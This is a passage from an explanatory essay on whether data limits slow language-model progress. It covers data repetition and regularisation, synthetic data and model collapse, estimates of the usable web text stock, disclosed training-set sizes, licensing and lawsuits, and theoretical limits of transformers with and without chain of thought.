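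This seemed to be evidence that left-to-right prediction caused much of the need for data. But *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes diffusion models' advantage mainly to the random removal of tokens, which acts as regularisation. In later experiments, left-to-right models with enough regularisation of their own did as well or better.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reached a similar result by giving both kinds of model strong weight decay. They used 100 million unique tokens, and these are the losses for models with 257 million parameters:

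| | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Masked diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss, so the remaining gap of 0.06 doesn't mean that the left-to-right model is better. Diffusion's earlier advantage of 0.28 came largely from comparing it with a poorly regularised left-to-right model.

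Xu and colleagues then combined the two ideas by training left-to-right models on both the normal text and copies with some tokens hidden, while keeping the strong weight decay. This lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The largest benchmark improvement was from 45% to 55% on yes-or-no reading questions, but guessing would score 50%, so this result is weak evidence about reading or reasoning.

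Their fitted formula also estimates how far more text would lower the loss if model size were not a limit. For an infinitely large, well-regularised model, it predicts a loss of 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, where *U* is the amount of text in billions of tokens. The predicted loss is 3.31 for 100 million tokens and 2.83 for 400 million, so four times as much text would lower it by 0.48, sixteen times the improvement from hiding tokens. Data is the binding constraint in these experiments, as one would expect from how researchers set them up.

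### Scale and price

Whether the savings would be as large for a leading model is uncertain, because the experiments are small:

| | Parameters | Unique tokens | Data saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 10 million to 8.7 billion | 100 million to 178 billion | Almost 4 times, by reading text four times |
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million to 1.4 billion | 200 million to 1.6 billion | 3.75 times measured, 5.17 extrapolated |
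| Lovelace and colleagues | 15 million to 1 billion, with checks up to 5 billion | 50 million to 6 billion | Not estimated |
| Xu and colleagues | 72 million to 1.4 billion | 100 million to 400 million | About 1.3 times, beyond strong weight decay |

Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is 84 times the largest amount of unique text in the table and more than 9,000 times the most that Kim and colleagues used. Their savings were about the same at every amount of text they tried, and their fitted curves imply that this would continue with more text. But they fitted those curves to only four amounts of text, the largest eight times the smallest. There is little evidence from bigger models. Muennighoff and colleagues mention Galactica, a family of models trained for 4.25 epochs whose loss kept falling throughout, but its developers didn't train a matching model on fresh text for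 comparison.

Even if the savings hold for leading models, they can be used only once. Kim and colleagues put growth at four times a year for pretraining compute and 3% a year for web text. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute calls for twice the text. At those rates, a 5.17-fold saving would cover about two and a half years of growth, and training on all the text four times would cover about two more. The experiments therefore support the Skeptic in Patel's dialogue on this point, although the remedies together would last several years, which is a long time in such a fast-moving field. Researchers may also find further methods in that time.

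The remedies also use extra compute. For 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss by using about 7,000 times the compute that is optimal for that much text under the Chinchilla formula. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of new data.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) gives a formula for dividing a fixed budget between data and compute. The formula uses the prices of both and has separate terms for the loss from a model that is too small, too little training, and overfitting. The loss is lowest when the last dollar spent on data reduces it as much as the last dollar spent on compute. In the paper's worked example, when data is as cheap as web text, the best plan is to train on it about 2.7 times and spend 12% of the budget on data. When data costs a thousand times more, as text written by experts might, the best plan is to train about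 1,250 times on a much smaller collection and spend 86% of the budget on it. With the same budget, the loss is 2.66 in the second case, compared with 2.14 in the first.

Bryant and Liu chose the constants for overfitting to illustrate the method, so the exact figures mean little, and 1,250 epochs is far beyond what most of these experiments support. Their own training runs were tiny, covering handwritten digits, small pictures, a physics problem and simple stories. However, they also refit the formula to five published sets of language-model runs, and across all nine sets it predicted the held-out results better than competing formulas in 16 of 18 tests. The example illustrates how scarce data can slow progress. A developer can replace expensive data with compute, but each further replacement helps less, and the model ends up worse than it would have been with cheap data.

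### Training on text that models write

Developers can also use compute to generate new training text. The best-known worry about such synthetic data is model collapse, in which quality gradually declines as each model learns from the output of an earlier one (e.g., Shumailov et al., 2024).

Suppose, for example, that the word "heron" makes up one in every thousand words of real text, and that a model learns word frequencies from a sample of a thousand words. There is a 37% chance that "heron" doesn't appear in the sample, in which case the model will never write it. A second model then learns from a thousand words written by the first, a third from a thousand words written by the second, and so on. The chance that the word has disappeared by the tenth sample is about 84%, and once it has gone it can't return. Real models train on far larger samples and can generalise from related words,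 so they would lose a word much more slowly, but they are still most likely to lose rare material.

But if every model in the chain also trains on the original thousand words of real text, any word in that sample stays available no matter how many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that keeping the real data avoids collapse. Kim and colleagues call this the most optimistic work on the question, but point out that its comparisons held neither compute nor the amount of data equal.

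Kim and colleagues ran a more controlled test with their 200 million tokens. They trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it write text without any prompt, then trained a new model of the same size and design on a mixture of the real and synthetic text. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the real text alone. It also did much better than the model that wrote its synthetic data. This is evidence against the claim that synthetic text always makes models worse, although the test covered only one round of training on synthetic text and can't rule out damage that builds up over many rounds.

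The result may seem paradoxical, since the first model was trained only on the same 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues suggest that training on another model's text works like a hidden ensemble, combining the patterns that the two models learn. On this account, the synthetic text helps the second model learn more from the real text but adds no new facts.

Another method is to have a model rewrite existing documents in different words. Xu and colleagues describe 2026 work by Kim and others in which adding more rewritten versions of web documents improved the loss on real web text. Such results are hard to interpret because the rewriting model may have been trained on much more text than the documents it rewrites. It can then add explanations, facts and styles from its own training, and an experiment that counts only the original documents will understate how much data the method needs.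 A small laboratory may not care, because it gets a better model either way. This matters more for a leading developer whose best model has already been trained on nearly all the available text, because no model trained on more text is available to do the rewriting.

Synthetic data can contain new information if something other than the model supplies it. For example, running code shows whether it works, and the training set can then keep only the code that does. Rewriting and self-training don't add information from outside the model.

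### When the text lacks the skill

None of these methods can help much when the training data completely leave out some kind of case. Marcus's networks learned to copy even numbers but not odd ones. Repeated training on the even numbers would not have fixed this, nor would combining several networks trained on them or adding new examples generated by one of those networks. Stronger regularisation might favour simpler rules, but the data would not determine which simple rule was right.

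Adding a different kind of data can help a model even when more of the same kind does not. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of their models' English text with Python code. Code could make up as much as half the data without lowering performance on the 19 language tasks. On two of the tasks, including a set of simple reasoning puzzles called bAbI, scores jumped as soon as any code was added. The researchers suggest that code teaches a model to keep track of how things change over a long text, a skill many of these puzzles require. If they are right, the models did poorly on the puzzles partly because their English text didn't demonstrate this skill well enough. The evidence is modest, however, since it comes from two tasks and models with 4.2 billion parameters.

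Related data can help with other shortages too. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites experiments in which good text in one language partly made up for a lack of text in another.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Olmo3-7B, a pretrained model, was trained further on long worked solutions. With the same number of training steps, many epochs on only 200 solutions led to better results on competition mathematics and difficult science questions than one pass over a larger set. A shortage of distinct solutions was therefore not the main limit at this stage. The model may have acquired most of the necessary skills in pretraining, with the 200 solutions mainly teaching it to use them. In that case, having few worked solutions would be less of a constraint than it appears, but the model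 would depend on what its pretraining text had covered.

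## How much data exists and who may use it

In the experiments above, researchers created a shortage by holding back text they could have used. Whether leading developers face a real shortage depends on how much usable text exists, how fast their training sets are growing towards that amount, and whether the text's owners will let them use it.

### Counting the text on the web

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024), which compares the stock of public text written by people with the growth of training sets. The revised version starts with the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, and uses Google's index as a proxy, with an estimated 250 billion pages. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At four bytes per token, that makes 1,750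 tokens a page and about 440 trillion tokens in all. The inputs are uncertain, especially the number of pages, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Simulations that allowed for this uncertainty gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

A second estimate, used as a check, starts from the number of internet users. Figures from the big platforms suggest that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Adding up the years gives about 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web. That total includes posts and pages that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper bound on the indexed web.

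Much of this text is poor training material. Earlier experiments had found that models improve when developers throw away most of the web text they collect. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from these experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They multiplied this amount by three to five, because a model can usefully train on the same text several times. Muennighoff's results would have allowed a factor of up to 15, but only with far more passes through the text than developers normally run.

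The middle values of these ranges, a fifth of the text and a roughly fourfold gain from repetition, give about 400 trillion tokens. In their summary of the revision, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the stock to be on the order of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The figure of 300 trillion tokens already counts repeated readings, so adding the fourfold saving from rereading would count that saving twice. The distinct, usable text is closer to 100 trillion tokens. The figure does not include the savings that Kim and colleagues got from regularisation and ensembles, since those came on top of repetition.

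### When training sets catch up

Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the amount of text on the indexed web grows by at most 10% a year. Training sets have grown much faster, by a factor of about 2.4 a year across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. By 2024, the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. At that growth rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years.

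A second projection, based on compute, applied the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter to a forecast of the largest future training runs. Under that rule, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues weighted the two projections equally and got a median date of 2028 for full use of the stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

The date depends little on the size of the stock and more on how fast training sets grow. The top of the 90% interval for the stock is ten times the bottom, but training sets that grow by a factor of 2.4 each year become ten times larger in 2.6 years. If they grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, going from 10 trillion tokens to 400 trillion would take about nine years.

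Training smaller models on more text brings forward the projected date when the text runs out. With a fixed compute budget, using five times as many tokens per parameter means dividing the model's size by √5, or about 2.2, and multiplying the amount of text by the same factor. Datasets grow by slightly more than that in a year, so Villalobos and colleagues moved the date from 2028 to 2027. At a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio, close to what Meta used for Llama 3 8B, the same budget requires ten times as much text and the date becomes 2025. A simple model of revenues and costs suggested that even the hundredfold ratio might be profitable.

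Epoch AI's 2022 forecast gave a much earlier date. Epoch AI says it expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024, although PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* gives the earlier forecast as 2026. The 2022 version counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. That estimate then grew about fivefold because carefully filtered web text was found to train better models than curated collections did, and by another two to five times because of research on training repeatedly on the same text.

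The revision therefore came mostly from researchers learning to use text they already had, rather than from newly discovered text. The stock of usable text depends on technique as well as on how much people have written, so better filters or training could enlarge it again.

Using all the available text would not necessarily stop progress. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a developer with a fixed 300 trillion tokens could keep making models larger, with gains equivalent to up to about a hundred times more compute before they levelled off. The earlier calculation from the corrected Chinchilla constants implies something similar, because unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed sevenfold, and seven times the text goes with about fifty times the compute. Villalobos and colleagues also thought developers would probably get past the shortage through synthetic data, other kinds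 of data and more efficient learning.

### What developers disclose

Two years later, some of this can be compared with real training sets. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish the number of training tokens. The figures below come from the technical reports *Kimi K2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and from Xiaomi's page on MiMo-V2.5-Pro. *CypherTurn* (2026), a benchmark paper, gives the figure for the older DeepSeek-V3. All six models are mixtures of experts, in which only some of the parameters process any given token, and training compute depends on those active parameters.

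| Model | Year | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 710 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 2026 | 42 billion | 27 trillion | 640 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 |

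Training sets that grew 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026. The largest set in the table is a little over half that size. DeepSeek's corpus held more than 32 trillion tokens, so V4-Pro was trained on its text about once. The corpus should therefore be compared with the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text, of which DeepSeek had used about a third.

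Smaller developers are further from the limit. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens, about 70% of them from Nemotron, a collection that Nvidia publishes. The training stages in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) add up to about 8 trillion tokens. The developers had planned about 8 trillion for the first stage alone but stopped it after 6.4 trillion, so a lack of text can't have been the reason.

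Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the size of their training sets. Villalobos and colleagues had to infer a figure of about 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra by applying the Chinchilla rule to estimates of their compute. Moonshot AI published the size of Kimi K2's training set but, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, launched Kimi K3 without disclosing the training data and promised a technical report later.

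This gap in the evidence matters because the open models used fairly little compute. With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. A closed laboratory that used ten times V4-Pro's compute, with the same ratio of text to active parameters, would need √10 times as much text, or about 104 trillion tokens. That is roughly all the distinct usable text in Epoch AI's central estimate. The table is therefore evidence that not everyone has run out, but it can't show whether the leading laboratories have. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted", but outsiders can't check that claim, for the same reason.

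### Getting permission

Some existing text is off limits to AI developers because many websites list pages that automated crawlers may not collect, or forbid the use of their pages for AI in their terms of service. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI data sets, examined three widely used collections of cleaned web text. *Nature*'s *The AI revolution is running out of data* (2024) reports that in their best and most heavily used sources, the share of tokens that site owners had put off limits to crawlers rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. By 2026, about 79% of large news sites blocked AI companies' crawlers, according to Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026), although the Brazilian magazine doesn't name the surveys behind this number.

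In Epoch AI's projection, developers would exhaust the stock less than six months sooner even if they lost a third of it, because training sets grow by half in that time. This probably understates the harm, since the audit found these restrictions among the sources that developers value most. But new restrictions don't remove copies that developers already hold, so they limit access to recent text more than older text and hold back newcomers more than established companies. Shayne Longpre, who leads the initiative, expects academics to suffer most if access costs money.

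The courts must decide whether developers need permission to use text for training. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital sued them in April 2024. The usual defence in the United States is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Developers argue that a model may learn from published text much as a person may.

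Two federal judges in California accepted fair use defences in June 2025, though their rulings do not bind other courts. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. He did not extend this to the millions of pirated books that the company had downloaded and kept. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued had not produced good evidence of harm to their sales. He added that in many cases training without permission would be unlawful.

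Anthropic settled the claim over pirated copies later in 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. If a book has 125,000 tokens, that is 2.4 cents a token, and V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would cost about $800 billion at that price. The payment was compensation for piracy, so it's a poor guide to the normal price of a licence. But it shows how sharply the cost of text could rise if courts required developers to pay for all of it. That would push them towards the expensive-data case in Bryant and Liu's worked example.

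Exame values News Corp's licensing agreements at about $400 million and Reddit's at about $60 million a year. Developers spend far more on chips, so the price of published text hasn't yet become a serious obstacle for the richest companies.

Private text is harder to obtain. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and they doubt that anyone could do so, because people wrote these messages without expecting a company to train on them, much of the text is of low quality, and rival companies hold separate parts of it. Companies also differ in how they use their customers' data. According to *Nature*, Zoom's terms of service in 2024 ruled out training AI on customers' content, while the transcription company Otter trained on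 recordings and transcripts after removing identifying details. Meta trained on audio and images from its virtual-reality headsets.

Businesses have another reason to refuse. Their records of how they do specialised work are part of what they sell, and a model trained on those records could offer the same work to competitors. A reader who commented on *A Stargate for Data* (2026), an essay by the AI researcher Will Depue, expects most large companies to insist that AI providers keep none of their data, and to switch providers if they suspect one of keeping it. The reader proposes a model that learns on the job inside the company's own systems and sends nothing back to the provider. The essay itself suggests buying whole companies for their data and persuading others to stop deleting their records.

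### What developers pay for data

Depue estimates that spending on data from outside suppliers totals roughly $7 billion a year, excluding the laboratories' internal work. He expects it to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to almost double every year. His essay also recommends data companies as an investment, so a second source is useful. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the news site Transformer, similarly reports billions of dollars a year spent on outside data, compared with tens of billions on compute. Transformer has no obvious stake in selling data, although the article's author discloses a partner at Google DeepMind.

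The Epoch AI estimate given earlier puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026 above Depue's figure for a year of data sales to all laboratories combined.

The gap narrows when internal work is included. Laboratories use compute to generate and filter training data, and Transformer cites guesses that this takes around 20% of their compute, worth billions of dollars at each company. Exame mentions industry reports that buying data accounts for as much as 30% of the cost of training some advanced models. Outsiders cannot check the methods behind any of these estimates.

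In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues noted that spending on compute was far higher than spending on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. These numbers show that it had not reversed by mid-2026, which is some evidence that compute was still the tighter constraint overall. The evidence would be stronger if developers could buy any data they wanted. Low spending on data may mean that data is plentiful, but it may also mean that the most valuable data isn't for sale.

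Paying people to create data is also slow. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers instead pay for small amounts of expert work, including RL environments, which are automatically checked tasks that models practise on. Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment builder Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that builders who hurry will "just produce slop" and that the supply of experts limits the work. Tasks that teach a model to resist malicious instructions, for example, need people who are very good at attacking models, and there are few of them.

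### What a count of tokens leaves out

A token count is a loose measure even of quantity, because it depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Motif 3* introduces a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token, and estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under the other tokenizers tried, at least a fifth more for the same text.

For anything other than text, the estimated amount of data depends almost entirely on how it is converted into units comparable with text. Villalobos and colleagues treat one second of video as 30 tokens, which makes the world's stock of video worth about 1,350 trillion tokens. At that rate, a child who is awake for twelve hours a day has seen about 2 billion tokens by the age of four, about a five-thousandth as many as a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens of text. Yann LeCun, one of the founders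 of deep learning, compares volumes of data instead, and calculates that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through sight as such a model gets from its text.

Data quality is even harder to measure than quantity. Villalobos and colleagues found no accepted measure of it, so they called one data set better than another if a model trained on it performs better at a similar size. Quality in this sense can only be known after training, and it changes as filtering improves. GLM-5's developers, for instance, trained a classifier to recover useful facts from web pages that ordinary filters rate as mediocre. The web also contains more and more machine-generated text. OpenAI alone was generating about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, and DeepSeek now filters out mass-produced pages to protect its models from collapse.

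A count of public text is least useful for judging which skills the data covers, because it leaves out skills that nobody has written down, such as the steps behind Forethought's finished spreadsheets. Depue calls this missing knowledge the "dark matter of the internet". Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine which data sets particular skills would require.

DeepSeek's own tests suggest that additional text helps some abilities much more than others. The company compared the base model of DeepSeek-V3.2 with that of V4-Pro, which was trained on about twice as much text and has more than twice as many total parameters. The score on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 28.3% to 55.2%. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 60.5% to 64.5%. Both models scored about 87.5% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks that mostly need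 several steps of reasoning, though a score that high leaves limited room for improvement. Coding results were mixed, with a large gain on one test and a loss on another.

The smaller V4-Flash helps a little to separate the effect of more training text from that of model size. It was also trained on about twice as much text as V3.2, but it has fewer than half the parameters. It scored slightly higher than V3.2 on SimpleQA Verified, at 30.1%, and slightly lower on MATH, at 57.4%. The extra text seems to have made up for the smaller size on facts but not on mathematics. The comparison can't establish the cause, because DeepSeek also changed the design of the network and the mixture of text. The scores are for base models, tested before any reinforcement learning.

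## What theory proves about transformers and logic

Extra text seems to have helped DeepSeek's base models more with facts than with mathematics. One possible reason is that no setting of a network's parameters can carry out the reasoning, so no amount of text would be enough. Computer scientists can examine this possibility by proof, without training a model. They ask which problems a transformer could solve, with any parameter values, as its input gets longer.

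### A fixed number of rounds

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, every position in the text collects information from other positions, through a mechanism called attention, and transforms the result. All positions do this at the same time, but no layer can start until the one below has finished. A model with 60 layers therefore does 60 rounds of work before it produces a token, whether the question has ten words or ten thousand, although a longer question requires more work in each round.

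Theorists compare transformers with circuits of simple gates, each of which turns one or more bits into one bit. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, and so the number of steps that must happen in sequence. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, with the number of gates growing no faster than a fixed power of the input length. These circuits can use NOT gates, as well as AND, OR and majority gates that read any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1.

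In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the number of bits in each of the model's internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. That is enough bits to record a position in the text or average over all positions, but too few to store a long input in one number.

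Similar limits hold under other assumptions about precision. Real models use a fixed number of bits, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this confines them to AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the TC⁰ limit to far more precision than any practical model has.

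TC⁰ includes many tasks, such as counting, sorting, and multiplying or dividing long numbers. But if some widely believed conjectures are true, it excludes solving systems of linear equations and working out what follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. Zhang and colleagues gave BERT puzzles of this last kind. Their hand-built networks needed more layers for longer proofs, as expected if the number of rounds is the limit.

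### Swapping the cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5, and a performer swaps two at a time. The model reads the list of swaps and must immediately say where each cup ended up. The performer swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 5. Cup A moves to position 3, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and returns to 1. Whether a swap moves A depends on where the earlier swaps left it.

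The order of the swaps matters too. After the first two swaps, A is in position 5, but it would be in position 3 if the performer had made them in the opposite order. So the model can't find the answer by counting how often each swap occurs. Counting does work for a light switch, which ends up in its original state after any even number of flips, and a fixed-depth circuit can count.

Combining the swaps in pairs is faster than following them one by one. One helper combines the first two swaps into a single rearrangement while another combines the next two, and so on down the list. The helpers then combine the results in pairs, round after round, until one rearrangement remains. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but it eventually exceeds any fixed number of layers. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve in this way, using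 gates that read two inputs each and a depth that grows like the logarithm of the input length.

Nobody has ruled out an even faster method, with a fixed number of rounds. David Barrington proved in 1989 that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into tracking five cups, so tracking them is as hard as any problem in the class. A fixed-depth circuit for five cups would therefore make TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class. Most theorists believe the classes differ, and the impossibility result for the cups holds only if they do. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that no one has proved that even one problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time lies outside TC⁰. The question was still open in August 2026, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's (2026) survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Fixed-depth circuits are known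 to exist for four cups or fewer.

Many practical tasks contain the same problem. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal list running computer code, tracking who holds what in a story, and following a chess game from the start and end square of each move. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) includes a proof that following five or more shuffled objects in a video is at least as hard as this problem.

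Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also proved that common state-space models, an alternative to the transformer, have the same limit. Older recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a memory, can track the cups with a single layer, but they are slower to train on large amounts of text because they work step by step. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. If so, the parallelism that lets developers train on trillions of tokens also restricts what the model can work out in one pass.

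These theorems concern perfect answers on inputs of unlimited length. For lists of ten swaps, a large enough circuit could store every answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the lengths at which the limit matters. The researchers trained small transformers on a close relative of the cup problem, with 60 possible arrangements. Without intermediate steps, models with two layers could follow about 8 moves, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110, so doubling the layers nearly quadrupled the number of moves. On much longer lists, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing. The paper also proves, assuming a slightly stronger form of the conjecture, that no fixed-depth circuit can do noticeably better than guessing on long random lists, so the difficulty is not confined to a few unusual cases.

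### Writing down the steps

Now suppose the model can write out the order of the cups after each swap:

| Positions swapped | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 1 and 5 | A D E B C |

To write a row, the model needs only the row above and the next swap. Each row it writes becomes part of its input, and it can use all its layers again for the next one. A thousand swaps need a thousand rows, but later rows don't need more layers.

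Li and colleagues generalised this idea. They proved that a transformer can simulate a circuit by writing the output of one gate at each step, so with *T* steps of chain of thought it can compute whatever a circuit with *T* gates computes, however deep the circuit is.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the length of its chain. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little. A chain that grows in proportion to the input is enough for the cups and any other task that involves tracking a fixed number of possible states. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps also grows as a fixed power of the input length.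 These problems include linear equations and puzzles about facts and rules.

The proof uses an idealised form of attention and slightly changes how layers rescale their numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 result that transformers with the kind of attention real models use can carry out any computation if there is no limit on the length of their chain of thought. The general claim that transformers cannot do logic is therefore false, but a narrower claim about transformers that must answer immediately is true if the conjecture is.

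Li and colleagues also tested whether the written steps help by adding computation or only by giving the model more information during training. They trained some models to predict the current arrangement of five objects at every position, but didn't let them read those predictions back. These models had the same information about the intermediate steps as models that wrote a chain of thought, but did much worse. Their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five answers, so more detailed training data did not make up for the missing steps.

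What the model writes also matters. In experiments by He and colleagues, models solved every list of up to 128 moves with a chain of thought, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers replaced the chain with filler. Filler gives the model more positions to work on in parallel, but it doesn't carry results from one pass to the next.

He and colleagues did the same to four open-weight reasoning models on mathematics problems. Accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because nobody knows whether those problems require long chains of dependent steps. Also, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering may do badly without it because the situation is unfamiliar.

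A model can also take the extra steps without writing text, by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares this approach with written chains. A separate program can also do the sequential work. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads each event and a separate component tracks the exact state. Proof checkers can similarly verify thousands of dependent steps outside the model, although someone or something still has to find the proof.

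### How long the chain must be

A chain of thought takes compute, so it matters how short it can be. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that theorists have proved few minimum lengths. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves some for a simplified transformer in which each attention unit looks at only one position at a time. In this model, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for the cups problem, for multiplication, for finding the median of a list, and for parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones.

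The proof needs no unproved conjecture, but it covers a simplified model that is weaker than a real transformer. Ordinary attention can average over many positions, and some versions of it can compute parity without a chain of thought.

Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on parity with inputs of up to 500 bits. The models still succeeded when they wrote down only about every third intermediate result, but not when the gaps were much longer. Shortening the chain did more harm in the 60-arrangement problem studied by He and colleagues, where accuracy stayed at chance whenever the chain had fewer steps than there were moves. Four-layer models could follow about 30 moves with no chain, so when the chain skipped only a few moves at a time, the network could probably represent a solution but training failed to find it.

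For problems like the cups, the need for sequential steps slows progress more than it blocks it. A model can handle longer problems by writing more tokens, but each token requires another pass through the network. Merrill and Sabharwal say that the longest chains covered by their theorem, though polynomial in length, would probably be impractical with a large model.

### What training can find

Parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, shows that a model can be able to represent a solution but fail to learn it. Fixed-depth circuits can compute parity, yet researchers have repeatedly found that transformers fail to learn it on long inputs without a chain of thought. Amiri and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin's explanation that flipping any single bit changes the answer, and only a very narrow range of parameter values makes a transformer that sensitive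 to every bit, so training tends to miss it.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a puzzle about rings. The model reads a shuffled list of links between points, which form either one ring of 2*n* points or two separate rings of *n* points. The task is to determine whether two given points are connected. Any *n* − 1 of the links look the same in both cases, so a model that has learned to combine fewer than *n* links does no better than guessing. Training usually strengthens whatever helps a little, but here nothing helps until the model has nearly the whole solution.

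A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the puzzle for *n* = 7 or more within 100,000 training steps. Each step used 512 new examples, for a total of about 51 million. Models with 25 million and 85 million parameters also needed much more training as the rings grew.

Abbe and colleagues proved that, on a variant with either one ring or three, a transformer that starts from random parameters can't learn to do noticeably better than guessing in any practical amount of training. The proof covers gradient descent, the standard training method, and averages each update over all possible examples, so more examples of the same kind would not help. They conjecture that transformers trained from scratch have this difficulty with every task in which the number of tokens a model must combine to get any clue grows with the input.

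They also proved that letting the model write before it answers doesn't solve the problem if training checks only the final answer. The model could represent a useful chain of thought, but training doesn't lead it to one. Transformers did learn such tasks when the training examples showed suitable intermediate steps. The best results came from a format in which each step depends only on the state before it, as in the table of cups. Models trained with this format on additions of up to 10 digits could add numbers of up to 18 digits. With a different layout of the digits, models trained on up to 4 digits could add numbers of up to 26.

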